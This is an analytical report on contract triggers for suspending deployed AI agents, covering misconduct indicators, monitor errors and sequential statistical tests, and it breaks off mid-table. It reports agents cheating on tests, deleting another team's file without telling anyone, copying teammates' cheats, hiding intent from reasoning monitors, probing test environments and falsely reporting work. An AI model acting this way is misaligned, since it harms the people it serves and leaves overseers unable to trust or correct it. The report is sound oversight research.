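An agent can behave badly while completing its task, and an auditor who checks only the result can miss it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something that the rules explicitly prohibit. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

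Gray Swan tests each agent on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
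| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With a range this wide, the insurer's choice of model probably matters more than the wording of its trigger. But the individual figures are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model would score 4% whether it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or in 4% of the runs of every scenario. In the first case, the insurer would want to know whether that one scenario resembled paying claims.

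AISI's tests gave different rates from Gray Swan's. In hacking exercises that AISI reported in July 2026, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%, according to the Chinese reporter 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because AISI tested models older than Gray Swan's best performers and used quite different tasks. A contract therefore can't take a threshold from one test and apply it to another.

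Whether behaviour is labelled as cheating depends on the detector as well as the agent. AISI used an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions, then labels both whole runs and single steps. It checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but it also could not rule out missed cases.

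Falsely flagging honest work can be just as troublesome. In the first experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 22% of the submissions that the detector flagged were honest. After the detector was revised, this fell below 1%. If a vendor and a customer had set their threshold with the first version, switching to the second would have lowered the measured rate without any change in the agents. The schedule should name the version of the detector and require both parties to approve a new one.

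Some misconduct takes much less judgement to detect. To find unauthorised actions, the auditor can compare the agent's log with a written list of the accounts and tools the agent may use. NIST advises test designers to set clear rules in the task prompt, and the same advice applies to real work, because an action is hard to call a violation if the agent was never given the rule. To find false reports of work done, the auditor can compare a statement such as "I phoned the claimant" with the phone records. Asking the agent is no substitute for these checks, because when AISI asked models afterwards about their cheating, the models said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

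A vendor could reduce the number of unauthorised actions by quietly lengthening the list of authorised ones, so any change to the list should need the customer's signature. The agent can also learn to evade the monitor. Vaid describes earlier research in which Baker and colleagues trained agents with a reward that depended partly on a monitor of their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A monitor that the vendor uses in training is therefore a poor basis for a trigger, and the contract should forbid the vendor from training the agent against the monitor named in the schedule.

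A vendor may reasonably object that a shortcut in a coding exercise is no reason to stop an agent that pays claims correctly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the opposing view, that petty cheating is a warning about higher-stakes work. There is some evidence for this. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also supports this view, although people who checked its test scenarios found that only 88% of those in which cheating could succeed worked as intended. But researchers deliberately taught the models in that study to cheat. Cheating on trivial tasks is a good reason to audit an agent more closely, but probably not enough to suspend it.

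### When agents copy each other

The usual formulas for setting a threshold assume that bad tasks occur independently. Vaid's 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, show that this assumption can be badly wrong when agents see each other's work.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test, while a dishonest one could write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

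When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's submissions. When the file showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

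If the insurer's agents share files in this way, bad tasks will come in bunches. A team that averages two bad tasks in every 400 might have none for nine weeks and 20 in the tenth. The auditor should therefore count affected teams as well as bad tasks, and after finding one case should check every agent that could read the same file. Tests of single agents are also a poor way to predict how a team will behave. The vendor could truthfully report that its agent cheats 7% of the time when tested alone and still deliver a system in which nearly every agent cheats.

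Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so nobody knows how often this happens among agents that handle claims or write letters.

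Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents in the networks were cheating when warnings were posted, compared with 30% when they were not. Adding a line to the file stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An auditor who finds cheating should therefore record it where the other agents will read it.

### Severe events and near misses

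Some events should trigger withdrawal the first time they happen. The insurer might list paying more than £50,000 to an account outside the agent's permissions, deleting records that have no backup, changing the agent's own logs, and entering another company's systems. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Stokel-Walker reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online in a separate UK safety evaluation (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

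People will agree more readily about events that leave a plain record, such as a bank transfer, than about "sabotage" or "attempted deception", which depend on what the agent was trying to do. A vendor can exploit doubt about intent by calling the event a malfunction or blaming an employee's careless instructions. The definition should therefore cover what happened and leave the cause to the later investigation.

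A failed attempt at misbehaviour can reveal nearly as much as a successful one. After incidents in outside tests of its models, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary that quotes the company's account, argues that the alert is the essential part and that every attempt, even an unsuccessful one, is a failure of alignment. Counting attempts is useful for a contract because blocked attempts should be more common than disasters and do no damage. The insurer could count each time its agent tries to open an account it has no permission to use.

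A vendor can reduce the number of blocked attempts by making the classifier less sensitive. A sudden fall in alerts after an update may mean that the classifier is missing more misbehaviour, so its settings should stay fixed unless both parties agree to change them.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents that overstepped their instructions. In 25 of them the agent also deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to rely on logs, although the collection can only include incidents that somebody noticed.

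### How well tests predict real use

Most of these rates come from tests, but a customer wants to know how often a model misbehaves on real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared the two in detail. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the newer model's release, the same grader checked its actual conversations, so the team could compare the predicted rates with the actual ones. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

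The team also examined one of OpenAI's standard tests, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, this test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The replayed conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

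Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. A customer with a trigger based on the test might have withdrawn GPT-5.1, even though it behaved better in real conversations.

Predictions of exact rates from replayed conversations were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and have since fixed what they think was the main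 one.

The insurer should be cautious about all these figures, because the study excluded business accounts, models used through OpenAI's API, and the coding agent Codex. An insurer's claims agent would probably belong to one of these groups. The team replayed about 120,000 of its own employees' Codex sessions with simulated tools, and an AI judge could barely tell the results from real sessions. That suggests the method can imitate an agent's work, but the study did not check a forecast for outside customers' agents.

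Outsiders can't usually get a developer's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predictions were within about a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories closest to agents' work, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting what the model has finished, than for the rest. An independent auditor could therefore use public chats to check a customer-service chatbot but not, for now, the insurer's agent.

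The auditor could check the grader as Sheahan and Carroll did, by replacing it with another model and seeing whether the results change. In their test, only 5 of 105 pairwise comparisons between models changed order. Both of their graders came from OpenAI, however, and might share blind spots, so an auditor should choose a second grader from a different developer.

All of this favours basing the threshold on the customer's own traffic rather than the vendor's test scores. The auditor could measure the agent's error and misconduct rates during its first two or three months of supervised work, and the parties could set the threshold from those figures.

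### Complaints, overrides and drift

Customers already have user complaints, which makes them the most obvious alternative to paying for audits. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, and rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. A vendor can also reduce the number of complaints by making the complaint form hard to find. Complaints are more useful for discovering kinds of failure that the contract's drafters didn't think of.

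A human override occurs when an employee reverses the agent's decision. If the insurer's staff overrode 6% of decisions in March and 2% in June, the agent may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading its work carefully. The insurer can find out by adding a few decisions it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

Drift is a change from the agent's usual pattern, such as a rise in the share of claims it rejects or in the number of files it opens per claim. Software can track drift without anyone labelling tasks. But a storm that damages thousands of roofs will also change the pattern, and real misbehaviour rates fluctuate considerably on their own. Williams and colleagues found that the rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, possibly because OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions. A baseline from one quiet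 week would therefore produce many false alarms.

Complaints, overrides and drift are too ambiguous to justify a suspension. They work better as triggers for a larger audit, which does the vendor little harm if the agent turns out to be behaving well.

### What no indicator captures well

Rare, deliberate deception remains the largest gap. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, and most customers will audit far fewer tasks. Deception is also harder to label than other failures, because it is meant to make the record look normal, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

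Graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to find out what it intended, but the customer usually can't see this reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the grader made predictions only slightly worse on average, but roughly tripled the error for cases in which a model concealed its uncertainty. Future models may also reason less openly, so even the developer could lose this evidence.

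A steady misconduct rate can also be misleading. AISI has warned that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If the insurer replaces its agent with a stronger one and the rate stays at 1%, those cases may be cleverer and more expensive. The insurer can limit that risk more reliably by restricting what the agent can access than by trying to measure its intentions.

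### Indicators fit for a contract today

The insurer could reasonably put six indicators in its trigger schedule now.

1. **Unauthorised actions per audited task.** The log and the written list of permissions settle most cases, and nobody has to judge the agent's motives.
2. **False reports of completed work per audited task.** The auditor can compare the agent's statements with phone, email and payment records that the agent doesn't write.
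3. **Clear task errors in a random sample, overall and for each group.** Two claims handlers will usually agree on them, and the vendor can't prepare the sample if the auditor draws it after the work is done.
4. **Blocked attempts to exceed permissions.** They give a warning before any damage, as long as the detector's settings stay fixed.
5. **Named severe events.** One occurrence is enough, so the parties don't have to estimate a rate, and events such as bank transfers leave records outside the vendor's control.
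6. **Break rate on a private set of attacks, measured after each update.** Using the same attacks makes the results comparable over time, and keeping them private stops the vendor from training the model on them.

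## Setting the threshold: sample size, false alarms and delay

The parties must set a threshold for each indicator in a trigger schedule and decide how many tasks the auditor checks. These two numbers determine how often the trigger stops a well-behaved agent and how long a badly behaved one keeps working.

Suppose a benefits agency has an AI agent that handles 40,000 cases a month, or 2,000 on each of 20 working days. Auditors check 20 randomly chosen cases a day, or 400 a month, and call a case bad if the agent took an unauthorised action in it. After a few months of supervised work, the agency and its vendor agree that a bad-case rate of 1% is acceptable and 4% is not.

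### Ruling out rare failures

If the auditors check *n* cases and find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad cases, *p*, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

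A month with no bad cases among 400 audited rules out rates above 0.75%. The insurer's restart condition, no unauthorised actions in 1,000 test tasks, rules out rates above 0.3%. At the agency's volume, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 120 bad cases a month.

The auditors need about 30,000 checks without a bad case to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and those checks would take more than six years. If they find one bad case, they need about 47,000 checks. A rate of 1 in 10,000 means four bad cases every month, but a random audit of this size would find one only about every two years. Random audits suit failure rates of around 1%. For much rarer failures, the agency needs a check that covers every case, such as software that compares the agent's log with its permissions.

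### Testing again every month

Suppose the agency tests its agent at the end of each month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of getting through 12 independent tests without one is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 54%. So the agency would have a 46% chance of suspending an agent that behaved acceptably all year.

The insurer's weekly rule is worse. If its agent takes unauthorised actions in a steady 0.5% of tasks, a sample of 400 will contain more than four of these tasks in about 5% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one suspension is 94%. An insurer that accepts a 0.5% rate would need a higher threshold.

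Teams that monitor AI products often repeat a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window of results each time a new result arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that this practice raised false alarms in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another, although nothing had changed in those runs.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted risk among the tests. If the agency will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, each monthly test can have about a 0.4% chance, which raises the threshold to 11 bad cases in 400. Each test would then detect a 4% rate of bad cases about nine times in ten. But an agent that goes wrong on the first of the month keeps working until the last day, and mishandles 1,600 cases in that time.

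The correction also works only if the parties choose the test before they see the results. In 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants over fears that too many patients were dying. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 transplants in the programme, mostly against a benchmark death rate of 15%. At the end of the series, three tests indicated too many deaths and four did not. The tests' chances of giving a false alarm at some point in the series ranged from 0.2% to 28%. Poloniecki and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the false-alarm risk of a test chosen after the bad results are in. That is a strong argument for naming the test in the contract, because otherwise a customer that wants to leave can look for a test the agent fails, and the vendor can look for one it passes.

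### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes how to test after every case while controlling the risk of error. The user first chooses two risks. The agency accepts a 1% risk of suspending an agent whose true rate is 1% (a false alarm) and a 5% risk of clearing an agent whose true rate is 4% (a miss).

After each audited case, the auditor updates a score, which is the probability of the results so far if the true rate is 4%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. The score starts at 1. A bad case is four times as probable at 4% as at 1%, so it multiplies the score by 4. A clean case multiplies it by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. The agency suspends the agent if the score reaches an upper line, *A*, and clears it if the score falls to a lower line, *B*.

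The two risks determine where the lines go. Every run of results that ends at the upper line is at least *A* times as probable at a 4% rate as at a 1% rate. The agency accepts a 5% risk of a miss, so at a 4% rate these runs should have a total probability of 95%. At a 1% rate, their total probability is then at most 0.95/*A*. To hold this false-alarm risk to 1%, the agency sets *A* at 0.95/0.01, or 95. The same reasoning puts the lower line at 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05.

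Here is how the score might move if the auditors found bad cases at the 9th, 31st, 52nd, 60th and 79th checks.

| Audited case | Bad cases so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 31 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 52 | 3 | 14.2 |
| 60 | 4 | 45.7 |
| 79 | 5 | 105.0 |

The score passes 95 at the 79th case, on the fourth working day, and the agency suspends the agent. The score drifts down between bad cases, so five bad cases in 79 are enough to trigger suspension, but five in 150 would not be.

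The average length of the test is the average final score divided by the average change per case, both measured on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a bad case adds 1.386 to the score and a clean one subtracts 0.0308. If the true rate of bad cases is 4%, the average change per case is 0.04 × 1.386 − 0.96 × 0.0308, or 0.0259. The test ends at the upper line (4.554) 95% of the time and at the lower line (−2.986) 5% of the time, so the average final score is 4.177. Dividing 4.177 by 0.0259 gives an average length of 161 cases.

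This standard formula slightly underestimates the average number of cases needed, because a bad case usually carries the score past the upper line. Corrected for this overshoot, the average is about 180 cases, and the real false-alarm risk falls to about 0.6%. At 20 audits a day, 180 cases take nine working days. In that time the agent handles 18,000 cases and gets about 720 of them wrong. A test with a fixed sample and the same two risks would need about 390 audited cases, or nearly 20 working days.

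The auditors don't have to calculate anything. The parties can turn the two lines into a table and attach it to the contract.

| Bad cases found | Suspend if the auditors reach this count by case | Clear if the count is still this low at case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 98 |
| 1 | – | 144 |
| 2 | – | 190 |
| 3 | – | 236 |
| 4 | 36 | 282 |
| 5 | 82 | 328 |
| 6 | 128 | 374 |
| 7 | 174 | 420 |

Each further row adds 46 cases to both limits.

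*AgentAssay* (2026) recommends Wald's test for checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse, but seems to overstate how much the test reduces the number of trials. For an agent whose pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%, the paper gives the expected number of trials as 34, compared with 109 for a fixed sample, a reduction of 69%. Wald's formula with the same settings gives about 54 trials, a reduction of about half.

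### One false-alarm limit for the whole contract

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but an agent that passes can still go wrong later. The agency could start a new round after each clearance, which would mean about 27 rounds a year. Even if the chance of a false alarm is only 0.6% per round, the chance of at least one in the year is about 16%.

Newer methods, called anytime-valid, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks the results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains them as a series of bets. The auditor starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the agent's rate of bad cases is 1% or lower. Each bad case multiplies the money by 4, and each clean one multiplies it by 0.97. If the rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.97, which rounds to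 1, so the auditor expects to gain nothing. By Ville's inequality, if the rate is 1% or lower, the money has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever growing a hundredfold. The agency can therefore suspend the agent when £1 has become £100, with a false-alarm risk of at most 1% however long monitoring continues.

The bets use the same multipliers as Wald's test, but here the score has no lower limit at which it resets, so detection is slow after a long period of good behaviour. If the agent runs at 0.5% for a year, the auditor's £1 shrinks to almost nothing. If the rate then jumped to 4%, the money would take about 11 months of audits to reach £100.

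The auditor can avoid this by dividing the original £1 into separate stakes. For a five-year contract, the auditor could start betting one sixtieth of it at the beginning of each month. A new stake must grow 6,000-fold before the total reaches £100, which takes about 355 audited cases, or 18 working days, if a fault begins at the start of the month. This is twice the delay of a single round of Wald's test, but the 1% limit now covers all five years. Zhou and colleagues divide stakes in a similar way because an auditor may need several attempts to find an agent's weak spot.

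Their own trial tested software that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. Its accuracy was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Their automated auditor learned to pick cases from the worst categories, and in some of their experiments 20 cases were enough for a verdict. The agency shouldn't expect a verdict that quickly, because its unacceptable failure rate is 4%, and a rate that low takes longer to distinguish from an acceptable one. An auditor that searches for failures also can't estimate the average rate, so the agency should keep its random sample separate from any targeted search.

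The delay depends on how much information each case provides. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) approximates the expected number of observations as the natural logarithm of 1/α divided by the average information per observation, where α is the permitted false-alarm risk. For the agency's undivided £1 and a 1% risk, that is 4.605/0.0259, or about 178 cases. Cutting the risk to 0.1% adds only another 89. If the parties brought the two rates closer together, for example to 1% and 2%, each case would provide much less information and the delay would be several times longer.

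Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to deployed models. In Li's experiments, an anytime-valid test raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged runs, against 75% and 67% for the rolling test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses an anytime-valid test to check whether a supplier has substituted another model without saying so. The test needed an average of 28 queries to detect a substitution in one case and 68 in another, but it couldn't detect a change of settings within 200. The agency could run such a check each morning and return to closer supervision if it detected a substitution.

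The mathematical guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that one such detector, used on forecasting systems, raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends counting alarms on data known to be clean and planning how to handle false ones. The agency could run its test during a month or two of supervised work before letting it trigger a suspension. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) found that nobody had yet applied these methods to assessing governance evidence, so few parties have experience to share.

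### Lessons from vaccine surveillance

Public health agencies have used sequential tests on live data for two decades. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink connects the vaccination and medical records of over nine million people, and since 2005 its researchers have frequently tested for harm from new vaccines. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, traces the urgency of this work to Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine that more than 500,000 babies had received before its maker withdrew it in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction.

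Data from the system later showed that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with separate injections, and US health officials changed their advice for young children. When a few recipients of a new meningitis vaccine developed a rare nerve disorder, the data showed no increase in risk, and vaccination continued. A trigger schedule can benefit a vendor in the same way, because its agent may stay in service after bad publicity if the audits are clean.

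Davis's team first used Wald's test, but its result depended on the size of the increase in risk they had specified beforehand. For one childhood vaccine, the test signalled a problem when they tested for a doubling of risk but found no increase when they tested for a 20% rise.

The agency's test has the same weakness. If the agent's true rate is 2%, twice the acceptable rate, a single round will clear it about seven times in ten, because its results look more like 1% than 4%. Repeated rounds would catch it after roughly three months. The Datalink solved this problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which estimates the increase from the data. The user sets only the permitted false-alarm risk and the maximum length of surveillance. MaxSPRT suits a contract whose parties agree what is acceptable but can't agree how bad a fault is likely to be.

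Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, simulated monthly tests on the past records of more than 43 million people. The tests signalled severe allergic reactions at the end of April 2021 and heart inflammation at the end of September 2021, both before the regulator acted. The researchers already knew which harms to look for, so a live system might have done less well. They also tested for a bowel condition that vaccines don't cause, and got no signal. The agency could run a similar check by counting something the agent can't affect, such as typing errors in claimants' letters. If that count jumps too, the auditors have probably changed how they work.

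Late data can make a product look safer than it is. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer staff (Gandhi, Iannacone et al., 2025), reports that Datalink researchers have waited as long as 12 weeks for records to fill up. If the agency learned of bad cases only when claimants won appeals, its agent would seem excellent for the first few months. Results can also change later. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that most plans for dividing the false-alarm risk assume that data from earlier tests stay fixed. In May, a tribunal might overturn an auditor's finding from April, so the schedule should specify whether the auditor then recalculates April's score.

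Early signals can fade as well. Gandhi and colleagues mention a shingles vaccine that at first appeared to increase the risk of a nerve disorder fivefold, but the apparent increase did not last. Only six of the 18 studies they reviewed followed up the first results with a more rigorous evaluation.

### Monitors that make mistakes

So far the auditors have labelled every case correctly. Software that checks all 40,000 cases will make mistakes, and when violations are rare, most of its flags will be wrong.

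Suppose the agent commits a serious violation in 1 case in 10,000, or four of its 40,000 cases each month. The agency buys a monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean cases. In an average month, the monitor flags 3.6 real violations and about 400 clean cases, so under 1% of its flags are correct. A trigger that suspended the agent at the first flag would take effect within about an hour on the first morning, almost certainly by mistake.

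The monitor is still worth having. Its 404 flags are about as many cases as the auditors can check in a month. Checking them would find, on average, about 3.6 of the four violations, compared with 0.04 in a random sample of 400. Most of the flags are false alarms, so the contract should count only violations that a person has confirmed. The agency should also keep the random sample, because the monitor will keep missing the kinds of violation it wasn't built to detect, but doing both would require more auditors.

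A similar test on British family doctors shows how hard it is to interpret flags. Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 of his patients. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) explains that a running comparison of actual with expected deaths could in theory have exposed him at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest, but nobody had the data. When researchers later applied this kind of chart to 1,009 doctors, it flagged Shipman and 11 others. Those 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. Spiegelhalter and Best want such charts to prompt cautious investigation, and the agency should treat its monitor's flags the same way.

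Human auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly label 1% of clean cases as bad, a perfect agent will appear to have a bad-case rate of 1%, and an agent with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of nearly 2%. With thresholds this low, a second auditor should confirm every case labelled bad before it counts.

If the monitor is itself an AI model, its supplier may update it without notice, which could change the count of violations. To detect such changes, Li uses a fixed set of 200 human-labelled examples. The monitor rescores one of them after every five new cases, and a separate test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human labels is growing. Since the examples never change, only a change in the monitor can widen the gap. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the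 other. With only 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 7% of runs.

The agency can also combine the monitor's labels with the auditors'. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) corrects a model's predictions on many cases with a small number of true labels. This gives more precise estimates than the true labels alone, so the agency could detect a fault sooner with the same 400 audits.

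### Failures that come in clusters

All these calculations assume independent cases, but agents that copy each other or share a faulty instruction produce bad ones in bunches.

Suppose the auditors check whole batches of ten cases that the agent handled together, so their 400 cases come from 40 batches. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in a batch and *r* measures how similar those cases are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *r* at 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and the 400 cases provide only as much information as 143 independent ones. A clean month then rules out rates above 2.1%, instead of rates above 0.75%.

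Clusters also cause false alarms in Wald's test. Four bad cases in a row multiply the score by 256, so one batch whose cases share a mistake can suspend the agent. The auditors can largely avoid this by picking cases at random from the whole day's work, because their 20 cases will then rarely include more than two from the same batch. A fault that affects everything for an afternoon will still produce several bad cases at once. Such a fault should suspend the agent only if nobody has fixed the cause, so the schedule could give the vendor a few hours to prove that the cause is fixed.

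Failures can also concentrate in one kind of work. Suppose disability claims are a tenth of the agent's cases, and it mishandles 10% of them and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 1.45%, and it will usually pass Wald's test. In Li's experiments, a test on pooled scores never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, while separate tests for each topic did. The agency could run a separate test for each of, say, six benefits. To keep the same overall false-alarm risk, it would have to multiply the upper line by six, which adds about 70 audited cases to the average delay for each benefit. It would also need to audit disability claims at a higher rate than other cases, or the disability test would take months.

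### Harms for which one case is enough

A severe event, such as a large payment to a stranger, should suspend the agent the first time it happens. Wald's test leads to the same result if the parties enter realistic rates. Suppose they would accept such an event once in 10 million cases but not once in 10,000. A single event then multiplies the score by 1,000, which takes it well past the upper line of 95 unless the auditor has let the score fall far below 1 during quiet months. Since the agent handles 480,000 cases a year, it would have about a 5% chance of causing one such event in a year even at the acceptable rate, but few officials would call that suspension a mistake.

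The Korean researchers, by contrast, required at least two cases before declaring a signal. Heart inflammation also occurs in people who haven't had a vaccine, so one case is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it. There is no similar background rate for an agent transferring money to an account outside its permissions.

The event does need confirmation, because monitors are often wrong. The agency could freeze the payment as soon as the monitor flags it, have a named official check the bank record within the hour, and suspend the agent if the payment is real. The agency also has to monitor every case, because auditing 1% of cases would miss 99% of the events.

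### Setting the threshold from costs

The 1% and 5% risks in the agency's test were conventional choices. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald lets the investigator decide which risks are acceptable. The agency can decide by estimating the monetary cost of its mistakes.

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs £200,000 in overtime and late payments. A faulty agent, with a bad-case rate of 4%, produces 60 more bad cases a day than an acceptable one. If each costs £500, including the hardship to the claimant, a day's delay costs £30,000. The agency expects such a fault once every two years. The table compares three upper lines for repeated rounds of Wald's test, with the lower line unchanged. The figures are approximate and assume that a fault starts at the beginning of a round.

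| Suspend when the score reaches | False alarms a year | Working days to detect a fault | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.85 | 6 | £170,000 | £90,000 | £260,000 |
| 95 | 0.17 | 9 | £35,000 | £135,000 | £170,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 13 | £3,000 | £200,000 | £203,000 |

Suspending at a score of 95 is the cheapest of the three options, but a good fallback makes a more sensitive trigger affordable. If the agency keeps enough trained caseworkers to take over, a wrongful suspension might cost only £20,000. The totals then become about £110,000, £140,000 and £200,000, and the agency should suspend at a score of 20.

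The agency can also cut the delay by auditing more cases when the evidence starts to build up. It might check 20 a day while the score is below 10 and 60 a day above that. Li tests a similar rule, which sends a larger share of cases to an expensive judge as the evidence rises. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the rule depends only on past results. The vendor has little reason to object to a bigger audit, because it costs the vendor far less than a suspension.

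The £500 is the most contestable figure. If the agency counted only its own paperwork, at perhaps £20 a case, the line at 1,000 would look by far the cheapest, but with that line a faulty agent would typically run for 13 working days before anyone stopped it. The vendor loses fees during a suspension and claimants lose money during a delay, but only the vendor helps negotiate the contract. The agency should therefore include the claimants' losses in its calculation and publish the figure it uses.

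## Getting evidence both sides can rely on

The benefits agency suspends its agent if the auditors find a fifth bad case by the 82nd check. The vendor may then lose its fee, so it should not count the bad cases. The agency isn't neutral either, since it may depend on the agent or want to get rid of it. The contract therefore has to specify where the evidence comes from and how each side can check it.

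### Who can supply the evidence

| Source | Access needed | Cost | Delay | Incentive to shade the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own reports | None beyond what the vendor has | Low for the customer | Hours to months | A bad result costs the vendor fees and reputation |
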